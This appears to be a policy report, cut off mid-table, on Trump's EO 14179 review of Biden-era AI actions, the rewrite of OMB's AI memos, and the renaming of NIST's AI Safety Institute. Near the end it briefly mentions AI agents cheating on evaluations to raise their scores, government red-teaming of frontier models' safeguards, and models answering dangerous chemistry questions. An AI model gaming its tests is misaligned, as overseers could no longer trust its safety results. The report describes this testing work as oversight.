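# Executive Order 14179's review of agency actions taken under Biden's AI order

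## What the order required, and what revoking an executive order leaves in place

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order (EO) 14179, on artificial intelligence, on January 23, 2025. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Trump used this one to set a new federal AI policy, call for an action plan, and order a review of everything agencies had done under EO 14110, President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. He had already revoked Biden's order on January 20, the day of his inauguration, through EO 14148, which also revoked dozens of other Biden actions.

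The two January orders are easy to confuse. For example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps an online catalogue of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions. Its entry on the January 23 order, *Executive Order 14179* (2026), lists the "immediate revocation" of EO 14110 and of "all actions taken under it" first among the order's key provisions.

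EO 14148 revoked Biden's AI order, EO 14110, three days before EO 14179 was issued. The text of EO 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". EO 14179 itself cancels none of the agencies' actions. Section 5 sets up a review, and agencies then have to deal with whatever actions the reviewers identify. The OECD entry is wrong on both points. It also dates EO 14179 to January 20, the date of EO 14148, so the entry may conflate the two orders.

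The White House is partly responsible for the confusion over which order revoked Biden's. The purpose section of EO 14179 states that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", yet none of the operative sections revokes anything. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), also credits "today's executive order" with revoking Biden's. But a note in the US Code, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces, attributes the revocation to section 2(ggg) of EO 14148.

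### What agencies had done under Biden's order

EO 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opened with eight principles for federal work on AI, covering safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. Most of the order assigned tasks to agencies. *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), a National Law Review article by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, notes that these include evaluations, reports, plans, frameworks, guidelines and best practices. The order also required companies developing certain powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

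On October 30, 2024, the order's first anniversary, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed every task due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all". This tally is the Biden administration's own and ends before inauguration day, though the gap is probably small. The law firm Wiley reported in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that, according to the administration, agencies had met their goals by the end of 2024 except for a few 2025 deadlines.

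The anniversary list includes binding regulations, such as a Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rule on transparency for algorithms in certified health software. It also includes employer guidance from the Department of Labor, a Commerce Department report on AI models whose weights anyone can download, and a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power. Some entries are actions that a later administration could not rescind, such as a United Nations resolution that the US had sponsored and the hiring of more than 250 AI specialists.

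### What the revocation did by itself

Trump revoked EO 14110 along with 77 other documents in EO 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). It is listed between an order on COVID-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section of EO 14148 discusses diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation, but doesn't mention AI.

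Section 3(b) of the same order already instructed the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House coordinating offices, to review all federal actions taken under the 78 revoked documents and to take steps to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". That instruction would have been pointless if revoking the documents had automatically ended the actions taken under them.

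Revoking an executive order does not by itself revoke the regulations agencies issued under it. An executive order can direct an agency to write a regulation, but the authority to bind the public with one normally comes from a statute, which stays in force when a president withdraws the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025), a legal briefing updated three days before the inauguration, describes binding rules as exercises of authority that Congress has delegated. Guidance, in which an agency explains or advises without the binding force of a regulation, also remains the agency's stated position until the agency withdraws it. Revocation immediately ends the order's instructions, so agencies no longer have to finish incomplete tasks or start new ones because of it.

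Some observers therefore saw little left to repeal. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* that agencies had already written their reports and recommendations. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," she said. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* likewise concluded that the repeal alone had little substantive impact because the tasks were essentially complete.

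Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) gave the opposite reading, reporting that the revocation "immediately halts the implementation of key safety and transparency requirements" for AI developers.

Bloomberg's reading is correct for one requirement. Biden had invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, to make companies report safety test results for their most powerful models, and the Philadelphia Inquirer story describes that duty as in effect until the day of the revocation. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but proposed rules are not binding, so the duty depended on the order in a way that a final regulation would not have. Little is publicly known about how the confidential exchanges worked, so it is hard to judge how much oversight the government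 lost.

Beyond that duty, the claim of an immediate halt is too broad. The US AI Safety Institute, which Bloomberg mentioned in the same passage, wrote voluntary guidelines and was still in place after the revocation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on how to operate, had issued two memos on government use and purchase of AI, and these also outlasted the order that had called for them. Givens was right about the reports, but finished work could still be undone, and within days of the revocation Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which put that work under review.

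### How the section 5 review works

Section 5(a) of EO 14179 applies only to work done under Biden's AI order, and it has four steps.

1. Three White House officials "immediately" review all policies, directives, regulations, orders and other actions taken under EO 14110, in coordination with the agency heads they consider relevant. The three are the president's assistant for science and technology, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser.
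2. Together with the heads of relevant agencies, they identify actions that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to," the policy in section 2 of the order.
3. Agency heads suspend, revise or rescind the identified actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".
4. Where an agency cannot finish the change at once, the science and technology assistant and the agency heads promptly take steps to grant whatever exemptions the existing rule or policy already allows, until the change is final.

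Section 5(a) requires agencies to act only on the actions that officials identify in the review, although the review itself covers everything done under EO 14110. Rescission is one of several options for an identified action, and an agency that revises two paragraphs of a document complies as fully as one that withdraws it. Describing EO 14179 as an order to rescind all of the work done under EO 14110 is therefore a mistake. The White House fact sheet may have contributed to it by describing a call to "revise or rescind all policies" and limiting this to those "inconsistent with enhancing America's leadership in AI" only at the end of a long sentence.

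Which actions the review flags depends on section 2, a single sentence that makes it US policy to maintain and extend the country's "global AI dominance". The sentence gives three goals for this policy: human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The section does not define dominance or give a way to measure it. Officials could call the testing of new models for weapons risks an obstacle, because it takes companies time, or a contribution to national security, which the sentence names as a goal. The order's words "or may be" give officials further discretion, since a possible conflict is enough to flag an action.

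Biden used the same phrase in an early order on climate and public health, which directed agencies to review everything the first Trump administration had done that might conflict with it, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing. That order was one of the 78 documents Trump revoked on January 20.

Analysts at the time could not predict the outcome from the text, because section 5(a) was compatible with all three possibilities the Council on Foreign Relations laid out. The administration might keep the measures that supported American leadership and remove the burdensome parts, repeal all the main Biden actions and start again, or repeal them without replacing them.

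The order also contains little to hold the reviewers to account. It sets no deadline for finishing the review and doesn't require them to report or publish anything. In the White House text, the 180-day deadline applies to the AI action plan in section 4, although the Council on Foreign Relations called the review a 180-day review. The only other deadline is in section 5(b), which gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memos. Under section 6, the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so an outsider could not use it to sue for a result.

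### What it takes to undo each kind of action

The phrase "consistent with applicable law" matters most for final rules. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, defines rulemaking to include repealing a rule as well as issuing one. An agency must therefore normally publish a proposal and consider public comments before it repeals a binding regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) contrasts this with guidance, which an agency can usually withdraw without any public procedure.

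| Kind of action | What undoing it takes | Example from the work under EO 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Final rule | A new rulemaking, with a published proposal, public comment and a reasoned explanation | HHS rule on algorithms in certified health software |
| Proposed rule | A decision to stop or withdraw it; it has not yet bound anyone | Commerce proposal on quarterly reports about powerful models |
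| Guidance | A decision by the agency, unless a specific statute demands more | Department of Labor principles for AI in the workplace |
| Memo required by statute | A rewrite, which needs no public comment; the duty to have a memo lasts as long as the statute | OMB memo on agency use of AI |
| Finished report | Nothing legally binding to repeal; the agency can disown it or take it offline | Commerce report on models with widely available weights |
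| Office or program | A decision by the agency to rename, reorganize or close it, within the limits of statutes and funding laws | National AI Research Resource pilot |

A court can strike down a repeal that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". To avoid this, an agency has to explain why it changed course, address earlier factual findings that contradict its new position, and consider people who have seriously relied on the old rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have uniformly held that suspending a rule, the first action listed in section 5(a), normally amounts to amending or repealing it, so the same procedures apply.

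An agency can skip public comment for "good cause", as the Environmental Protection Agency did in January 2017 when it postponed 30 rules for 60 days. It can also delay a rule that has not yet taken effect while a court case over that rule is pending. Congress can cancel a recent rule through a fast-track resolution, which also bars the agency from issuing a similar one.

A few days after EO 14110 was revoked, lawyers at Hunton thought it unclear whether the revocation affected final rules that rested even partly on the order. Administrative law is fairly clear that a rule already in effect keeps its legal force until the agency completes a repeal, a court sets it aside or Congress overturns it, though the agency may enforce it less energetically.

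These protections covered only a small part of Biden's AI program. The anniversary list has few final rules among its many reports, guidance documents and programs, and officials could undo most of the rest quickly. Guidance that survived probably did so because officials wanted to keep it or never got around to removing it, not because procedure protected it.

### What is public about the results

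No list of the actions that officials identified under section 5(a) appears to be public. Soon after the order, FedScoop's *Trump orders review of Biden admin's AI work* reported that the National Science Foundation said only that it was carefully reviewing all the executive orders, and that the White House did not answer a question about the research computing pilot. The most visible result of section 5 came from its separate instruction to OMB, which replaced its two memos in April 2025.

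The wider review under EO 14148 left slightly more evidence. Trump gave the two directors running it 45 days to submit a list of further Biden orders to rescind, and in March 2025 he rescinded 19 more executive actions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Rescinds Additional Harmful Biden Executive Actions* (2025). Those were presidential documents, however, so the rescissions do not show what the reviewers concluded about the agencies' own work.

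On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which EO 14179 had called for. In the introduction, the White House claims that Trump "rescinded the Biden Administration's dangerous actions on day one", which, like the OECD entry, blurs the distinction between revoking the order and rescinding the actions taken under it. Two pages later, it states more precisely that he rescinded EO 14110. The plan does not list any actions flagged under section 5, but it does treat the research computing pilot, whose fate had been unclear in January, as something to build on.

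The plan directs OMB to work with all agencies to "identify, revise, or repeal" existing regulations, memoranda, guidance documents, policy statements and other measures that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". It cites as authority EO 14192, a January 31, 2025 order on deregulation across the government, rather than section 5 of EO 14179. Unlike section 5, the instruction would also cover a rule unrelated to Biden's AI order, such as one from 1995 that slows the use of AI in hospitals.

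Two months later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was still asking the public to identify federal statutes and regulations that hinder AI, in its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Wiley's *Advancing AI Action Plan, OSTP Seeks Comment on Regulatory Barriers* (2025) links the request to the action plan and gives October 27 as the comment deadline. The request went well beyond EO 14110, so it is weak evidence about the state of the section 5 review.

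### Connecting a change to the review

With no official list, the evidence has to come from individual cases, but a Biden-era AI document that disappeared in early 2025 might have been removed under one of several other instructions. On January 20, 2025, the White House froze new and pending rules. According to the law firm Covington (2025), agencies had to withdraw rules awaiting publication and consider postponing recent ones by 60 days, and the freeze extended to guidance. EO 14148 added its own review and an instruction to end diversity programs.

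A change can be tied to the section 5 review if an agency took the original action under EO 14110 and the document that changed it cites EO 14179. If the later document cites something else or gives no reason, the connection to the review is unproven. If the original action did not come from EO 14110, section 5(a) never covered it. For example, the action plan recommends revising the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the framework was published before Biden's order, which mentions it as a step already taken.

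Applying this test takes some judgment because the Biden White House credited actions to the order liberally. Its anniversary list includes a home-valuation rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, although the order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators like the bureau. The list also includes an HHS civil rights regulation that carries out a section of the Affordable Care Act. The test can also miss cases, since an agency can take guidance off its website without citing anything. A citation of EO 14179 shows the reason an agency gave for an action but doesn't prove that the three White House officials had flagged it.

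## The two OMB memos on government use of AI

EO 14179 names only two documents for revision, both OMB memos. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, set rules for how agencies use AI. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, covered how they buy it. OMB had 60 days, until March 24, 2025, to revise them.

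OMB dated the replacement memos April 3, ten days late. They are *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22. Some commentary gives other dates. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), for example, dates the memos to April 15 and the main compliance deadline to April 15, 2026. The deadline was April 3, 2026, 365 days after OMB issued M-25-21.

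The link between the OMB memos and EO 14179 is unusually clear. M-24-10 cites EO 14110 as one of its bases, M-25-21 opens by citing EO 14179, and the White House announced that the revisions came "at the direction of the Executive Order". OMB coordinated the revisions with the president's assistant for science and technology, one of the three officials in charge of the wider section 5 review.

### Why OMB replaced the memos

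Each new memo "rescinds and replaces" its predecessor. OMB could not have cancelled M-24-10 without replacing it, because the *AI in Government Act of 2020* requires OMB's director to send every agency a memo on using and buying AI and to update it every two years for ten years. OMB acknowledges in a footnote to M-25-21 that the act "required the issuance of this memorandum". Within 180 days of each version of the memo, every agency must publish a plan for following it or state that it does not use AI and does not expect to. OMB issued the buying memo under a similar instruction in the Advancing American AI Act, which also requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses.

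OMB still had to issue a memo because of the 2020 act, but the act doesn't explain why so much of M-24-10 survived. Congress asked for recommendations on removing barriers to AI while protecting civil rights, and for best practices on finding and reducing discriminatory effects. The section of the act on the memo doesn't mention chief AI officers, impact assessments or a duty to shut down AI that falls short of OMB's standards. When a commenter questioned OMB's power to order such shutdowns, OMB (2024) replied that the two statutes supported it. Statutes can support a requirement without demanding it, though, and OMB could probably have met its obligation in 2025 with a much more limited memo. The act's deadlines had not proved strict either. The first memo was due in September 2021, but OMB didn't issue M-24-10 until March 2024.

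### What OMB kept and what it changed

Both memos on AI use apply only to the government's own AI, and both leave out national security systems.

| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | One at every agency; minimum pay grade of GS-15 at smaller agencies | One at every agency; minimum of GS-14 at smaller agencies |
| Coordination | Interagency council under OMB | Chief AI Officer Council under OMB, which ends after five years unless OMB extends it |
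| Inventory of AI uses | Annual and public, with some exemptions | Annual and public, with some exemptions |
| Risk category | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | A single category, "high-impact AI" |
| Impact assessment | Required; agencies should not use AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Required; adds a cost analysis and the signature of the person accepting the risk |
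| Pre-deployment testing | Required, in a real-world context | Required, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Human oversight | Required for decisions that could significantly affect rights or safety | Required, in a form suitable for high-impact uses |
| Notice | Duty to tell people who interact with the AI and are likely to feel its effects, and people about whom it leads to an adverse decision | No specific duty |
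| Appeals | Human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Opt-out | A human alternative to rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Only in pilot projects, when possible |
| Discrimination | Duty to test for disparities between demographic groups, reduce unlawful or harmful ones, and stop if unlawful discrimination remains a risk | Duty to document potential effects on civil rights and any planned mitigation |
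| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides; agency publishes a summary | Same test and same duty to publish |
| American AI | No stated preference | Agencies should maximize use of AI developed and produced in the US |

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in areas that include civil rights, privacy, access to services such as housing and credit, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. A use is still high-impact if a human checks the output. The merged definition leaves out damage to the climate or environment, which M-24-10 had counted as a safety impact.

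Both memos also list uses that agencies must presume to be in the risk category. M-24-10 has 28 entries and M-25-21 has 15, partly because the newer memo merges two overlapping lists. FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* noted that the new list no longer mentions election integrity or copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. The new list also omits detecting emotions and catching students who cheat. An unlisted use can still be high-impact if it meets the definition.

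Less visibly, M-25-21 also narrows when the presumption applies. M-24-10 applied it to AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed outcome, while M-25-21 applies it only to AI that serves as a principal basis for the decision. Under the old memo, only the chief AI officer could take a listed use out of the category, after a documented risk assessment. Now another "appropriate agency official" can do so by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, who can reverse the decision. Both changes make it easier for an agency to conclude that the risk practices don't apply.

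### The duties applied to a benefits tool

Suppose an agency wants to use a model that scores applications for a disability benefit, and caseworkers will rely mainly on the score to approve or deny claims.

Under M-24-10, the agency would have had to presume the tool was rights-impacting, because it affects eligibility for a critical government service. Before using it, the agency would have had to write an impact assessment, test the tool in realistic conditions, and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. It would also have had to consult affected communities and check whether the tool was less accurate for some demographic groups, including because it used data that stand in for race or age. If the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have had to stop using the tool for decisions.

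The agency would have had to tell applicants that it was using AI and notify anyone whose claim it denied as a result, giving contact details and explaining any right to appeal. Where practicable, it would also have had to offer human reconsideration and let applicants choose a human process from the start.

Under M-25-21, the agency must presume that the same tool is high-impact. The tool still needs testing, an impact assessment with an independent internal review, trained staff, monitoring and human oversight. The assessment must cover possible effects on civil rights, but OMB no longer specifically requires the agency to compare the tool's performance across demographic groups.

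An applicant who is denied can still ask for human review and appeal, when appropriate. But the memo does not require the agency to disclose that it used AI, so the applicant may not know there is an AI error to contest. Other laws may require the agency to explain the denial. The applicant also has no general right to opt out, and the agency could run a small, temporary version of the tool as a pilot, applying the risk practices only "where practicable".

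### The buying memos

M-25-22 largely keeps the structure of M-24-18. Agencies still have to involve staff from different specialties in a purchase, test products where practicable, guard against dependence on one vendor, and write the risk practices for sensitive uses into contracts. M-24-18 had already recommended a ban on vendors training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent, though Brookings presents the ban in M-25-22 as new. The older memo also told agencies to seek contract terms requiring vendors to disclose serious AI incidents, generally within 72 hours, and, where appropriate, share bias test results. It had detailed terms for biometric systems and general-purpose generative AI, such as labels identifying synthetic images. M-25-22 has none of these specific terms, though OMB promised separate "playbooks" on biometrics and generative AI. M-25-22 adds the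 preference for American AI and sets a 200-day deadline for a shared online library of purchasing tools, which M-24-18 had only suggested.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to follow M-24-10's risk practices or stop using AI that did not meet them, unless they had an extension or waiver. M-25-21 gave them until April 3, 2026, to document compliance with its new version of the practices, and again required them to stop using AI that fell short. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

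The Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most substantial work. It filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the standards. The deadline seems to have had some practical effect, although the evidence comes from the agencies themselves.

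Other agencies' answers show why self-reports should be treated with caution. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed the monitoring procedures and independent review as incomplete. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

The Energy Department reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, so the risk practices no longer applied to them. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The reclassification may well be correct, since a general office assistant is not usually a principal basis for decisions about people. The Environmental Protection Agency also reclassified a records management system as not high-impact, and its one deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements.

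The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventory and did not respond to FedScoop. They may still have complied, since an agency can document its practices without publishing them promptly. Homeland Security had also been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. But its lack of disclosure matters more than most agencies' because it deploys some of the government's most sensitive AI, including Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from photographs.

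Later reports suggest that the problems continued. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21 presumes pre-employment screening to be high-impact, so under this advice a tool's classification depends heavily on whether it merely supports a decision or serves as a principal basis for it.

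The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses of AI by April. In September, its inspector general called for better classification of such uses and for an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 had required large agencies to convene such boards within 90 days.

In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The next day, Will (2026) reported an Agriculture Department technology official's assessment that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the AI loop (*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If that assessment holds for the department's high-impact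 uses, the department will struggle to provide the human oversight that M-25-21 requires.

### Continuity or looser protection

Brookings finds the continuity between the Biden and Trump memos "more striking than the change". The Trump memo keeps the officers, council, inventories, assessments and waivers, as well as the duty to stop non-compliant uses. Brookings describes public disclosure of waivers as an addition, but M-24-10 already required it, which makes the case for continuity slightly stronger. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who worries about how agencies apply the rules, also told FedScoop that the new memo kept many of the earlier risk practices.

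*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group, is more critical. Langevin argues that the new memo loosens agencies' duties and leaves them so much discretion that protections will vary with their staff and money. The missing notice and opt-out duties, the weaker provisions on discrimination and the pilot exemption support her claim that the duties are looser, but two of her other examples do not. She calls the new standard for waivers more permissive, but its wording is the same in both memos. She also describes a move from continuous monitoring to periodic reassessment, although M-25-21 still requires ongoing monitoring.

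The two readings are compatible on most points. OMB kept nearly everything agencies use to manage AI internally, and most of what it removed had protected people outside the government. Brookings' broader claim that OMB chose to "reinforce" the Biden-era structure goes too far, because OMB removed those protections.

The 2026 record supports Langevin's point about uneven practice, but the looser wording is probably not the main cause. The agencies that posted no update had fallen behind on reporting that both memos require. She cites a 2023 study, which predates both memos, that found nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish required AI inventories. She also points to lost capacity, since 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025 and the administration cut whole digital teams, including Homeland Security's AI Corps.

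## NIST and the AI Safety Institute

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, did much of the technical work that EO 14110 called for. NIST does not regulate AI companies, and its AI guidelines are voluntary.

EO 14110 ordered NIST to write a set of documents, but it did not order the AI Risk Management Framework, which was older, or the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up separately. News coverage often treats all three as one body of Biden-era work.

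### How the institute began

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on November 1, 2023, while Vice President Kamala Harris was in London for a British summit on AI safety. Biden had signed EO 14110 two days earlier. The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST without legislation from Congress.

EO 14110 does not mention AISI, but it gave NIST tasks that the institute took on, such as writing guidelines for testing powerful models. Revoking the order therefore ended some of AISI's assignments but had no legal effect on its existence. The section 5 review clearly covered the guidelines. It is debatable whether the review also covered AISI, because it is unclear whether the office itself counted as an action taken under EO 14110.

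According to a White House fact sheet from the day of the announcement, AISI would evaluate dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance for regulators on algorithmic discrimination, transparency, privacy and the labeling of AI-generated content.

### From AISI to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But AISI had never issued a regulation, and its guidelines were voluntary.

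Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks, several of which continued AISI's work. The center would still write voluntary guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with AI developers, and test models for capabilities that threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also keep coordinating tests with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

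Lutnick also gave the center a larger role in competition with foreign countries. He told it to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people adopt foreign systems, and check those systems for backdoors and foreign influence. It would also represent the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and work toward American dominance of international AI standards.

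The institute's name no longer includes "safety", and its task list omits discrimination, transparency, privacy and content labeling. The shift had started by March 2025, when Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness. NIST instead asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness. Those last two goals also appear in the policy sentence of EO 14179, so the order had probably influenced NIST's work by then.

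The June statement does not cite EO 14179 or any other executive order. It describes Lutnick as acting "under the direction of President Trump", which could refer to the section 5 review, a conversation or general policy. The statement therefore does not establish a connection between the review and the institute's conversion.

### What became of the testing agreements

In August 2024, AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. Later that year, AISI and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings.

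Both companies kept working with the center after it became CAISI. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take control of the session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a business day.

NIST (2026) told its outside advisory committee that by March 2026 the center had "3 MOUs with Frontier labs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) states how two parties will cooperate and is usually nonbinding. These MOUs gave the center access to models before and after release and waived the companies' terms of service so that its staff could try to break the safeguards. NIST did not name the labs, so the presentation does not show whether the 2024 agreements are still in force in their original form, but the kind of access they provided clearly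 continued. In June 2026, Trump signed a separate order on government access to models before release.

Outsiders may now learn less about American models than they did in 2024. Under the MOUs, the center is to share its results with developers confidentially. Most of the model evaluations the center has announced by name since June 2025 are of Chinese systems, including several from DeepSeek and two from Z.ai, according to NIST's list of the center's news. The action plan called for some of this work, including tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

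In February 2025, after Trump had signed EO 14179, AISI announced an agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The agreement has lasted through two changes to the institute's name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the agreement's first product, DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale tested about 30 leading models on DualChem and found that they usually answered even when they recognized that a question could be dangerous.

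### Whether AISI was abolished

AISI continued in practice under Trump. The office stayed within NIST, kept testing for the same national security risks and kept its partners. It still works with its British counterpart, which has also replaced "safety" in its name, with "security". AISI's consortium of outside organizations had more than 290 members in March 2026, when NIST was planning to "re-envision" the consortium. NIST describes the June 2025 change with the word "re-established", which could mean either a new body or a reorganized one.

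MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That description is accurate for the national security testing, which was most of AISI's public work, but less accurate for the parts of the 2023 plan that Lutnick left out.

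The center's priorities also shifted further after Carson spoke. In the March 2026 presentation, NIST gave it five focus areas. The first two were spreading AI through the US economy and shaping international conditions to favor the adoption of American AI. The others were tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI and protecting it from adversaries. The center may have a conflict of interest because it promotes the adoption of American models while testing them for danger. AISI's original mission did not create this conflict so directly. There is no public evidence that it has affected a test result.

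The phrase "demonstrable risks" could also have narrowed the research, because some risks that concern AI safety researchers, such as a system escaping human control, are partly predictions. So far the center has not read the phrase very strictly. It has published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations to raise their scores, which affects whether anyone can trust safety tests.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

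The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), almost certainly because of an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and "AI" with "SI". *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives its number as EO 14434.

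The order applies to correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other documents that are not statutes, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, but the order applies the term to everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. A simple program that recommends which forms to inspect could therefore count as superintelligence.

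The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider. Kratsios holds one of the three posts responsible for the section 5 review, but nothing suggests that the new terminology came from that review.

NIST last edited its main topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on September 30, the day after Trump signed the order. By October 28, FedScoop was calling the center "recently renamed". The exact date of the change is unclear because no separate notice of the new name appears to be public. The order doesn't fully explain the wording, since swapping the terms would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". Someone therefore chose to rearrange the title, perhaps to keep the acronym close to the old one.

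The change seems not to have affected the center's duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks that Lutnick announced in June 2025, in nearly the same words. Apart from the new terminology, the only difference is that "NIST staff" replaces two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

### The House bill

No statute establishes the center, so a later commerce secretary could rename it again or close it. On June 25, 2026, the House Science, Space and Technology Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the center a legal basis and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

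Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the bill, proposed authorizing $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed a cap on hiring technical experts, because nobody yet knew the right numbers. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

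The bill does not appear to have become law, since NIST was still using the name CAISSI in late November rather than the one in the bill. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The unanimous vote shows that, a year and a half after EO 14110 was revoked, both parties on the committee wanted to make permanent an office that the Biden administration had set up.

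### The documents NIST wrote under EO 14110

EO 14110 gave NIST 270 days to write several guides for AI developers. NIST published the three documents below on the deadline, July 26, 2024, the third as a draft.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
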